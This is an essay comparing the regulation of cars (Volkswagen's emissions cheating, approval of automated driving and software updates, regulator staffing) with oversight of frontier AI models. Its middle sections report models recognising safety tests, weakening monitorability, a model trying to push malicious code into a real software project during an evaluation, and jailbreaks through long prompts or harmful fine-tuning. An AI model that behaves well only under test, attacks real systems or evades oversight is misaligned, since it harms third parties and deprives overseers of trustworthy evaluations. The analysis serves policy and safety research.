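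Other carmakers have done better in court. On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample cars made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, in litigation involving about 1.6 million claimants. The carmakers largely won this first stage, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The judge found limited breaches, and compensation for them remained undecided, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. The carmakers have since asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*.

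A car can pollute much more on the road than in the test without containing anything that detects the test. Several manufacturers, for example, reduced exhaust treatment in cold weather, but the controls worked well in official tests, which took place at 20 to 30°C. The manufacturers argued that the reduction protected the engine, a justification the European Court of Justice has accepted only in narrow circumstances. Whether a manufacturer detected the test or merely designed for its temperature can decide a court case, although it makes no difference to people breathing the exhaust.

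### Why European approval missed it

The European Union had also banned defeat devices, but its approval authorities did not look for them. Manufacturers could prepare a test car with unusually hard tyres, taped-over gaps in the bodywork and a disconnected alternator, mostly to reduce its measured fuel consumption. Manufacturers also paid the technical service that tested their cars, and the approval authorities of 28 countries competed for the manufacturers' fees.

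These weaknesses in approval do not fully explain why Volkswagen succeeded. Its software responded to the driving pattern, so even an independent laboratory would have passed an ordinary car taken from a dealer and run through the standard cycle. The American authorities were not competing for business, yet the software deceived them for about seven model years. American law also required manufacturers to list any feature that reduced emission control in normal driving, but Volkswagen left the software off its list.

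Europe's more damaging failure was that officials did little with evidence they already had. The Joint Research Centre published its road measurements in 2011. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) reported on 15 modern diesel cars driven for more than 140 hours and 6,400 km. On average, they emitted about seven times the European limit. Most of the data came from members of the working group that was preparing a European road test, so those members knew about the excess emissions a year before the scandal. National authorities could have asked each manufacturer to explain the high emissions, as California did, but none pressed the matter far enough.

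Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. A technician drives with portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, in town, on country roads and on motorways. At first the road test allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Legislators later cut this to 1.43 times and, for the newest types, to 1.1. Manufacturers must also disclose their emission strategies to the approval authority and justify any that reduce emission control. The current approval rules add tests of cars already on sale and let the European Commission order recalls and impose fines. In the United States, the EPA announced within a week of its first notice that it would screen for defeat devices, and the 2017 settlement required Volkswagen to test its own cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed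 it.

In roadside measurements, diesels approved under the road test emit far less NOx in normal traffic than those approved just before it, which suggests that the test has worked quite well. The test applies only within limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can still design for those limits, but they cover much more of ordinary driving than the old cycle did. The reform did little about cars already on the road. The ICCT estimated in 2023 that about 13 million diesels with extreme emissions were still in use in the European Union and Britain.

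### How often models suspect a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It matters most in alignment evaluations, which are staged situations that show whether a model would deceive people or get round a restriction given the chance. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass these evaluations and still be dangerous in use.

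The highest recent figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI was investigating how easily a monitor, often another AI model, could catch an agent misbehaving by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

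The 96% is how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It does not measure how sure the model was, whether it then behaved differently, or how often it has the same suspicion while doing real work for a customer. Volkswagen's software was useful to the company because it could tell laboratory tests from ordinary driving. A model that suspected a test in nearly every conversation, real or staged, would not be distinguishing between them, and its test results might then be a fair guide to its behaviour.

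Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect of test awareness on behaviour. In its audits, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong (cheema, 2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% can't be meaningfully compared with AISI's 96%, because the two figures measure different things in different tests. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, in which direction or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a choice can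 be anything from giving a politer answer to deciding not to break a rule.

The size of the effect matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 10% of opportunities when it does not. It suspects a test in 96% of test cases and in 5% of real ones. Out of 1,000 test cases, only 40 would be informative, and testers would see about four failures in those, a rate of 0.4% across all 1,000. In real use the rate would be 9.5%, about 24 times as high. If the model suspected a test in 90% of real cases instead, the rate in use would be only 1%. Testers who knew only the figures from testing could not tell the two situations apart.

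OpenAI has reported the same trend in its newer models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by using other AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of cyberattack skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would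 harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

An AI agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation can do more harm than one that takes it seriously, whereas a Volkswagen that mistook a road for a laboratory would only have run cleaner. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less often, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the drop. Tests on rollers and on the road were enough to settle the equivalent question for the Jetta, but the two organisations could not settle it for Claude even with the transcripts.

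### METR's review

Test awareness also makes it harder for a developer to show that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that serious hidden misalignment (a lasting tendency to pursue aims the developer did not intend) was very unlikely in its models. The argument relied partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an assessment of the current ones. Anthropic listed as one limitation of the argument that test awareness might be more common than it believed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had warned in March that such awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

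In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

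If the reviewers are right, that reassurance will stop holding as models become more capable, and the argument will have to rely more on tests of behaviour just as models get better at recognising them. Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledged that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the models, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That review also judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

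### Recognition that nobody intended

People at Volkswagen decided to cheat. They held meetings about the software, explained it to their superiors, misled regulators and destroyed documents. Investigators could find the code and question the engineers who wrote it.

A model can come to treat tests differently without its developer writing code for that purpose. Models can learn what AI tests look like from the many descriptions in their training text. Developers then train them partly in artificial situations and reward good behaviour there. That could teach a model to behave well generally, or only in situations that resemble training, and it is hard to tell which from test scores. A developer who repeatedly discards versions that fail a test and keeps those that pass may also unknowingly select for models that recognise tests. Emissions controls that happened to work best at the test's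 temperature are a closer parallel than Volkswagen's software, although carmakers at least knew what settings they had chosen.

This difference affects who deserves punishment more than what a regulator should prohibit. European law defines a defeat device largely by its function, which is to sense conditions such as speed or temperature and reduce emission control in normal use. An AI rule could similarly require developers to correct any model that behaved substantially worse in use than in its tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers who knew about the difference and concealed it would face heavy penalties. Without such a rule, developers would have an incentive not to check whether their models behaved differently in use.

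### Which remedies still work

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's software because they measured emissions during ordinary driving. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model is to check its answers to real requests, with customers' private details removed, or to send it requests from ordinary accounts. Making a test unannounced achieves less for models than for cars. It stops the company from preparing a special version, but the model gets no advance notice of any request, so its ability to recognise a test depends on whether the request looks like normal work.

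Some behaviour is too dangerous to test in real conditions. Driving the Passat to Seattle added only a little pollution to the air, but testers can't let a model attack a real hospital to find out whether it would. They have to build a simulation, which the model may recognise, or accept some contact with the outside world, which is how AISI's test came to involve a real software project. Better simulations will help, but they have to keep improving as models do.

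Monitoring in use avoids the problem of making tests realistic, and regulators are starting to rely on it for automated vehicles as well. A company that hosts a model can review the model's activity all day, which no carmaker could do with a Jetta in 2014. But monitoring catches misbehaviour only after it has begun, so it suits actions that a monitor can block or reverse. It also depends on the models' reasoning text, which AISI finds less and less reliable, and it does not cover models that people run privately.

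Access to a model's internals is potentially the most valuable remedy. European approval authorities can now inspect a car's software, and an engineer who reads it properly can find a rule that detects the test. A model's weights contain no such readable rule, and the tools for interpreting them are approximate. But researchers can run a model through the same situation twice, suppressing the internal signs of suspicion in one run, and compare the results, which is awkward to do with a car. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Routine experiments of this kind would provide much of what Cheema found missing.

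None of these remedies would have been enough against Volkswagen without the regulators' power to withhold the next certificate. For more than a year the company answered questions without giving the real explanation, and it confessed when it could not sell its 2016 cars. An AI regulator that can only request explanations would be in a weaker position, particularly if the developer does not know the explanation either. It would need the power to limit a model's use until someone finds the explanation.

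Outsiders also need to be able to publish their findings. West Virginia University spent about $69,000 on its study and did not need Volkswagen's permission. Researchers can buy ordinary access to a hosted model for far less and learn a good deal from it, but only the developer can let them examine the model's internals or the records of its real use. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let embedded outside assessors see more, though the companies can still redact some of the assessors' findings.

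## Approving self-driving software that keeps changing

Volkswagen's 2014 software update altered cars that regulators had approved years earlier. Manufacturers can now use the mobile network to alter a whole fleet overnight. Self-driving cars also rely on software trained on data, so engineers have to discover much of its behaviour by testing. Approval authorities have therefore had to work out how to examine a system that no fixed list of tests can cover, and when a change makes that examination out of date. Regulators of frontier models would face both problems.

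### Where the system may drive

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems, the hardware and software that together do all the driving in stated conditions. The manufacturer chooses these conditions, called the operational design domain, which can include the weather, time of day, type of road and district. The regulation covers driverless vehicles that stay within a predefined area or follow a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

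Suppose the Alder's manufacturer builds a driverless taxi for one city district, for use at up to 50 km/h and never in snow or thick fog. The taxi must recognise when it is about to leave those conditions. If thick fog comes down, it must alert any remote operator and carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing to a halt in the safest place it can find, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s². It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Restricting the taxi to these conditions makes it less useful but easier to approve, because the manufacturer has to prove it safe only within them.

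The manufacturer must also declare any automated driving function that is built into the car but switched off. That function has to meet the same requirements before anyone uses it.

### Why test drives are not enough

The regulation prohibits "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose doing a comparable job in the same domain. Its suggested limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. A fleet of 1,500 taxis, each driving 12 hours a day, would drive for about 6.6 million hours a year, so at that limit it would kill about two people every three years.

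Nobody can check such a low rate by test-driving. If deaths occur randomly at a rate r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, testers would need about 30 million hours without a death. A hundred taxis driving day and night would take 34 years to cover that, and a major software update would arguably mean starting again.

The manufacturer therefore has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. For the taxi, the main claim would be that it is no more dangerous than a taxi with a driver. The manufacturer would then list what could go wrong, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, a failed camera or a lost connection to the remote operator, and explain how the design deals with each. It has to work back from possible accidents to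 the parts that might cause them, and forward from failures of each part to the accidents that might result. It must show that the risk does not rise overall or in any of the scenarios that matter for safety, so unusual care with pedestrians could not make up for endangering cyclists.

The authority spot-checks whether the argument is logical, the car works as described and the testing plan is thorough enough. It can inspect confidential analysis at the manufacturer's offices. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

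### Checks on the manufacturer's argument

An obvious weakness of a safety case is that its author wants a particular conclusion. The regulation compensates by requiring the authority to examine several other things as well.

The authority audits the company's safety management system, meaning how the company designs, tests and releases software and tracks failures. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. If it lapses, the authority must reconsider the approvals that depend on it, and can withdraw them.

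Simulation lets engineers try thousands of rare or dangerous situations, but the results are useful only if the simulator is realistic. Even a very good simulator cannot replace the physical tests. The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with those of physical tests, state the limits within which the simulator is reliable, and keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval. It must be able to rerun a randomised simulation exactly.

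For those tests, the authority or its technical service runs or watches a minimum set on a track and on public roads, and the authority chooses the combinations of speed, bend and obstacle. Some of the requirements are very precise. Suppose another car cuts in front of the taxi, which is closing on it at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The rules assume that the taxi takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 to reach its full deceleration of 6 m/s². It must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

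13.9 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 1.41 seconds,

which corresponds to a gap of just under 20 metres, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Regulators can write this rule because braking follows known physics. They have no similar formula for how much persuasion a language model should withstand.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report relevant incidents to the authorities. Each car records collisions, failures and emergency manoeuvres, along with the software version running at the time. AI developers could easily record the model version with each incident too. Without it, an incident report may be of little use once the developer has replaced the model.

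METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report already resembled the assessment of a safety case. An approval authority that found the same weaknesses could refuse the certificate, but METR could only publish its opinion.

### Parking first, then the world

Until 2026, European driverless vehicles could get whole-vehicle approval only within the small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step toward lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. It caps speed during valet parking at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path, a stricter rule than the one for driverless taxis. The manufacturer remains solely responsible even if another company runs the car park. The operating manual must contain a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain.

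Starting with parking makes sense because a slow car can nearly always stop in time. An AI regulator could similarly relax its limits first for services whose mistakes are minor and reversible.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they set common safety requirements and a shared validation method. The method resembles the European one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a vehicle-rule tracking site, summarises the proposal as requiring a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and virtual, track and road tests. The law firm Sidley's note on the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says drafting took roughly ten years and the rules rely on the safety case instead of a single pass mark.

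The rules come in two parallel texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of the 1958 Agreement, who recognize each other's approvals, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. A Global Technical Regulation is for countries outside that agreement, such as the United States and China. The UN official in charge expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

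The new rules apply to any type of journey, as a professor pointed out in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The European regulation lists particular uses. The new rules are also unfinished. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called them a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology. In May the drafting group still had "system updates and thresholds" on its list of issues to address, according to a status report on GlobalAutoRegs. For now, the most detailed international rules on updates are in an older regulation that also applies to ordinary cars.

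### How a car's software gets updated

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers vehicles that can receive software updates. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the European Union has applied it since 7 July 2026 to all new complete cars whose manufacturers update approved features after registration. The agency, Britain's approval authority, describes its work under the regulation as an audit that includes interviews with the people involved.

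The manufacturer first has to show that it can manage updates safely. Under UN Regulation No. 156, it must be able to identify every software version, work out which other systems an update might affect, and find the cars that should receive it. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The car needs a separate approval, and must be able to return to its previous software, or at least to a safe state, if an update fails halfway.

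To help regulators identify the software, each set of approval rules can have its own software identification number, which covers all the software relevant to those rules. The number for steering, which is regulated under UN Regulation 79, is called R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, with hashes or similar codes to reveal any alteration. Every new version gets a new entry in the register, but the identification number changes only if the update leads to an extended or new approval.

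Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an approved system or adds, alters or switches on a function. It must also check whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether the change affects the approval in any other way. If the approval is affected, the manufacturer contacts the approval authority, which can accept that the car still complies or ask for more tests.

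Three updates to the Alder would have different outcomes.

| Update | Effect on the approved system | Identification number | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the steering system's fault log | None | R79SWIN stays at 0023 | Unchanged |
| Make the lane-keeping system steer more firmly | Old steering tests no longer cover the car | R79SWIN goes from 0023 to 0024 | Extended |
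| Switch on driverless valet parking, using sensors already fitted | A function that no authority has approved | A new number under Regulation 2022/1426 | New approval for the driving system |

For the spelling mistake, the manufacturer records its reasoning and sends out the correction. The numbers in the second row come from an example in Zastrow (2021), *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, a presentation on behalf of the carmakers' association. The authority updates certificate 00322 from extension 00 to extension 01. The manufacturer then tells the authorities that cars already on the road may receive version 0024, informs the owners and installs it. At the next roadworthiness test, an inspector can plug into the car and check that its software is authorised.

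Valet parking needs much more work, because the manufacturer has to define an operational design domain, write a safety case and pass the parking tests. The existing approval does not cover this use of the sensors, even if they were in the car when it left the factory. The whole-vehicle approval would probably need an extension as well.

The manufacturer makes the first assessment of which updates matter, so the system relies on it to judge correctly. The register limits abuse because an authority can compare it with the software in a car. But it was unclear which authorities could see the register. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asked whether anyone except the authority that granted the approval was expected to have access. If only the approving authority could see an AI register, other countries could not check whether a model had changed since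 its approval.

### Stricter filing in China, and Tesla in Europe

In China, a manufacturer must file every software update with the industry ministry before sending it to cars, under rules the ministry introduced in 2022 and tightened in February 2025. If the update changes technical parameters that the ministry has approved, the manufacturer must also show that the car still complies. Updates to automated driving functions, as opposed to driver assistance, need the ministry's approval first. A manufacturer that uses an update to fix a safety defect must treat the update as a recall, so it cannot fix the defect quietly. Since January 2026, new types of car have also had to meet a standard on software updates with requirements similar to those of Regulation 156.

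Filing every update gives officials a complete history without requiring them to test each update. This approach would suit hosted AI models because a developer could send the information automatically. When OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, officials could have used a filing to match complaints to the update within hours, though the filing would not have prevented the release. However, officials might receive thousands of filings and leave them all unread.

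Tesla's supervised driving system, sold as FSD (Supervised), shows how long approval can delay a product. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible, so European law treats the system as driver assistance. American customers have been able to use test versions since 2020 without government approval. In Europe, the RDW, the Dutch approval authority, approved the system in April 2026. Tesla's application relied partly on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and partly on the exemption procedure for new technology. An amendment published on EUR-Lex makes systems that meet Regulation 171 eligible for European whole-vehicle approval in unlimited numbers.

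European drivers waited more than five years for a feature that Americans already had, and some might have driven more safely with it. The delay also spared other road users in Europe five years of test versions, including those that Tesla had to recall in the United States in 2023. Nobody has good enough figures to say which effect was larger.

Tesla's self-driving software is probably the car software most like a frontier model. A neural network turns camera images into driving decisions, and retraining it can change the car's behaviour at any junction. Engineers can usually tell which functions an edit to conventional steering code will affect, but after retraining a network, the manufacturer has to test it to find out which behaviours have changed.

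### Which changes would reopen a model's approval

The software identification number could avoid the main problem with hashes, which change even when a model's behaviour does not. A developer could record the hash of every version in the register but change the official number only when earlier test results might no longer apply. Customers and inspectors would then see a new number only when something important had changed.

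The three questions from Regulation 156 (do the documents, the test results or the approval itself need changing?) can also apply to changes to Birch, the hypothetical model with a choice of tools and filters.

| Change to Birch | Suggested outcome |
|---|---|
| New screen design for the chatbot | None |
| Rounding the weights to save memory | Confirmation, after repeating a sample of the tests |
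| Fine-tuning on a company's customer-service records | Extension, after an automatic safety test |
| Letting the model run code or make payments | Extension, with tests of what it does with the tool |
| Increasing the context from 100,000 to a million tokens | Extension, with tests at the new length |
| Removing the filter for dangerous requests | New approval, which the regulator may well refuse |
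| Training a new model from the beginning | New approval |

Fine-tuning is the change most likely to cause unnoticed problems. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming. A regulator should therefore require a fresh sample of tests after any change to the weights before accepting the old results. This reverses the usual assumption that the old results still hold unless the developer sees a reason to doubt them.

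Retesting a model after each change can take little computation compared with training it. Suppose 10,000 companies each fine-tune their own version of a model with 100 billion weights, and the developer sends each version 30,000 test requests, enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests. If each answer has 500 tokens and each token takes about two operations per weight, the tests need about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 0.3% of the computation used to train the model on 15 trillion tokens. Grading the answers would add to the work, and people would have to examine the suspicious ones, but most of the testing could run overnight.

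New tools change what harm a model could do, even though its weights stay the same. The rule about switched-off driving functions is useful here. If the developer had built a payment tool into Birch but disabled it, such a rule would mean the regulator knew about the tool from the start and could require tests before anyone switched it on.

Increasing a model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, can create new risks. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that a user could overcome a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with faked conversations in which an assistant answered dangerous questions. The method worked better as the number of conversations increased, up to the hundreds. Tests with short prompts would not have found this weakness. A longer context also lets an agent work on a task for longer, so mistakes have more opportunity to build up.

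Removing a safeguard is the clearest example, because the safety case depends on it. Birch's version for vetted security researchers has a weaker filter, so its safety case would have to rely on the vetting instead. If the developer then offered that version to the public without vetting, the approval should no longer apply, even though the weights, tools and filter would be unchanged.

Developers release updates so often that a regulator would be overwhelmed if it had to decide on each one. To avoid this, it could adapt the process for assessing planned changes in the valet-parking rules. A developer would describe in its original application the kinds of update it expects to make, the tests it will run each time and the results that would stop the release. It would then need only to file a notice for updates within the plan. The European Union's AI Act already takes a similar approach to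 high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, requiring no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and that were part of the original assessment.

### The one-third rule

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider with its own legal duties. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, a fraction the Commission described as indicative. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

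This rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from paperwork meant for frontier developers, but it is a poor guide to risk. To use a third of the computation that trained the 100-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to fine-tune it on five trillion tokens. A typical business might use 100 million, 50,000 times fewer. Yet Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid most of its safeguards. Adding a tool or removing a filter uses no training computation.

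The rule is also most lenient for the largest models. If training the original took 10²⁶ operations, a company could use 3 × 10²⁵ to modify it without becoming a provider. That is three times the European systemic-risk threshold for a newly trained model.

The Commission's guideline is meant to determine who must document a model, not when it must be retested, and the original provider still has to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life. The Commission also acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at first. But the guideline would do harm if legislators used it as a test for re-approval, and they may be tempted to because it is one of the few numbers available. A better rule would require new tests whenever a change could affect the results of the original safety tests. A computation threshold could serve as a backstop, so that a very large modification would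 need new tests whatever its purpose.

### A model with no stated domain

Every step in approving the driverless taxi depends on its operational design domain, which sets the hazards the safety case must cover, the tests the authority runs and the conditions under which the taxi must stop. A general-purpose model has nothing comparable. The same chatbot may help with homework, a divorce and a chemical experiment within an hour. Testers cannot sample everything people might type in the way they can sample the streets of a district, and there is no equivalent of fog to signal that the model is operating outside the conditions it was tested for.

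One reply is to approve a model for named uses. A regulator could approve Birch for answering a bank's customers, based on a safety case covering wrong balances, fraud and confusion among pensioners. If somebody asked for medical advice, the service would decline or pass the conversation to a person, much as the taxi pulls over in fog. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems work roughly like this, since they apply to purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring.

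Approval by use would work for many ordinary services but would miss the risks that make frontier models a special concern. Nobody would seek approval to sell a model for planning cyberattacks, but someone could use a model approved for programming to plan one, perhaps by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks. A model can't verify a user's stated purpose the way a self-driving taxi can verify its location by satellite.

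Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on subjects. The 30 km/h cap on valet parking works even when the car's software misinterprets its surroundings. A service could prevent a model from spending more than €100, contacting computers outside the company or running for more than an hour without a person's consent. Ordinary software could enforce these limits whatever the model tried to do, so they would form a real operating domain. They would not stop a model from providing dangerous information, which it can do without using any tools.

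The other reply is to approve a model against named hazards. The developer would have to show that, in any permitted use, the model does not give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and does not try to escape its operator's control. Vehicle law has precedents for this too, since a car must meet its exhaust limits whatever the purpose of the trip. A short list of hazards also gives testers somewhere to start, and the leading developers already organise their safety frameworks by hazard.

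It is better to approve a frontier model's weights based on hazards, and to approve what a company builds with the model based on its uses and permitted actions. The original developer would make the safety case on weapons and loss of control once, and the bank would add a much smaller one about its customers. If the bank then connected Birch to its payment system, only the bank's approval would need extending, unless the connection made one of the named hazards more likely.

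The regulator would still have to decide how much risk is unreasonable. It can compare the taxi with human drivers, whose accident record is well known. For biological weapons, it might compare what novices achieve using the model with what they achieve using an ordinary search engine. But such trials are slow and can only use harmless substitutes for the real task, and attacks are too rare to calculate a rate like deaths per hour. Any list of hazards will also be incomplete, so the regulator would have to reconsider it whenever a new model could do something earlier ones could not.

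## What the size of the vehicle fleet says about the scale of oversight

A legislature would want to know how many staff a regulator would need to approve frontier models and the services built on them. More than a billion vehicles carry number plates, which suggests both that governments can keep track of almost anything and that they need an enormous bureaucracy to do it. To choose between these conclusions, one has to count vehicles and designs separately and find out how many people work on each.

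### Vehicles in use and vehicles sold

The world had about 1.55 billion motor vehicles in use by 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Motor vehicle*, which attributes the figure to the carmakers' association OICA. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Vehicle Use Indicators, World, 1950-2025* covers only cars and gives 6.9 people per registered car in 2025, or roughly 1.2 billion cars. Sales of new cars and commercial vehicles reached 99.8 million in 2025, up 4.7% from 2024, according to OICA (2026).

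The figures for individual countries do not all count the same things.

| Place | In use | New each year | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 1.55 billion (2023) | 99.8 million (2025) | Cars and commercial vehicles |
| United States | Just over 280 million (2023) | About 16 million (2024) | In use: all registered vehicles, including motorcycles; new: cars and commercial vehicles |
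| European Union | About 256 million (2024) | About 10.6 million (2024) | Passenger cars only |
| United Kingdom | 42.3 million (end of 2025) | 2.6 million (2025) | In use: all licensed vehicles; new: all first registrations |

The EU fleet figure comes from the European carmakers' association, as reported in Rematec's *2026 ACEA’s report, remanufacturing always at the forefront*. The British figures come from the Department for Transport's *Vehicle licensing statistics 2025* (2026), and the count of vehicles in use excludes those whose keepers have declared them off the road. China's police counted more than 440 million registered vehicles at the end of 2024, but that total includes motorcycles, so it can't be treated as a share of the 1.55 billion.

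### Who examines the designs, and who pays

The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, issued 23,149 type-approval certificates in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2026). This is far more than the number of new car models in Britain each year, partly because systems and parts can have their own certificates. The Alder, with its 40 approved systems and parts, could account for 40 certificates before the one for the whole car. The total also includes off-road vehicles.

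The agency did this with the equivalent of 275 full-time staff, of whom 198 were professional or technical. They also oversaw 4,287 assembly plants and carried out 1,188 production audits. If each audit covered one plant, the average plant would have an audit about every three and a half years.

The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023 to 2024* gives the number of certificates in 2022–23 as 17,470, and the number has risen by a third in the two years since. The number of vehicles on British roads grows by only about 1% a year, so fleet growth can't explain the increase. New rules probably explain more of it, since Britain has been introducing its own approval scheme after leaving the European Union. One trade body told the government that "approval spikes" inevitably follow regulatory changes that apply to all vehicles. An AI regulator that rewrote its tests every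 year would cause similar spikes in its own workload.

Registration takes far more people than type-approval. The DVLA employs roughly 6,000 people, about 22 for every person at the approval authority. It handled 99.4 million customer transactions in 2024–25, 84% of them digitally, according to IoTA's *DVLA annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025). These include driving licences and vehicle tax as well as changes to the vehicle register. The agency also raised more than £274 million by selling personalised number plates, nearly nine times what the approval authority cost to run.

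Manufacturers are supposed to pay for approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency charges by the hour for its engineers' examinations, and the government expects it to cover its own costs. But the hourly rate has been £89 since 2006, and in 2024–25 the agency had income of £22.3 million and costs of £31.0 million. Taxpayers covered the difference. The agency's *VCA Fees Increase Consultation Response* announced a new rate of £134 from 1 November 2026, subject to Parliament's approval. The rate would be £192 for specialists who analyse cyber security, emissions software or the safety case for an automated driving system.

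Only 14 of the 261 organisations consulted replied. Half of them thought the standard increase was unfair, and the rest either thought it was fair or answered "don't know". But 12 of the 14 called the speed of turnaround very important, and one trade body described timely approval as "make or break" for some of its members. AI developers would probably feel the same way, because a month's delay to a new model would matter much more to a company that spends billions on computing than paying for a few thousand hours of a regulator's time at £192 an hour.

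Hiring would be the harder problem for an AI regulator. The British agency has had trouble attracting specialist engineers, and seven of its contractors and agency workers earned more, on an annualised basis, than its chief executive. Frontier developers pay their researchers far more than carmakers pay engineers. If an AI regulator's fees were set in law and left unchanged for 19 years, it could not compete for staff, so an AI statute should let the regulator raise its fees as its costs rise.

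### Counting models, developers and users

The research group Epoch AI has a list, running only to mid-2025, of 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk. Twelve developers made these models, and OpenAI and Google made 14 of them. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out. It did not count fine-tuned versions separately.

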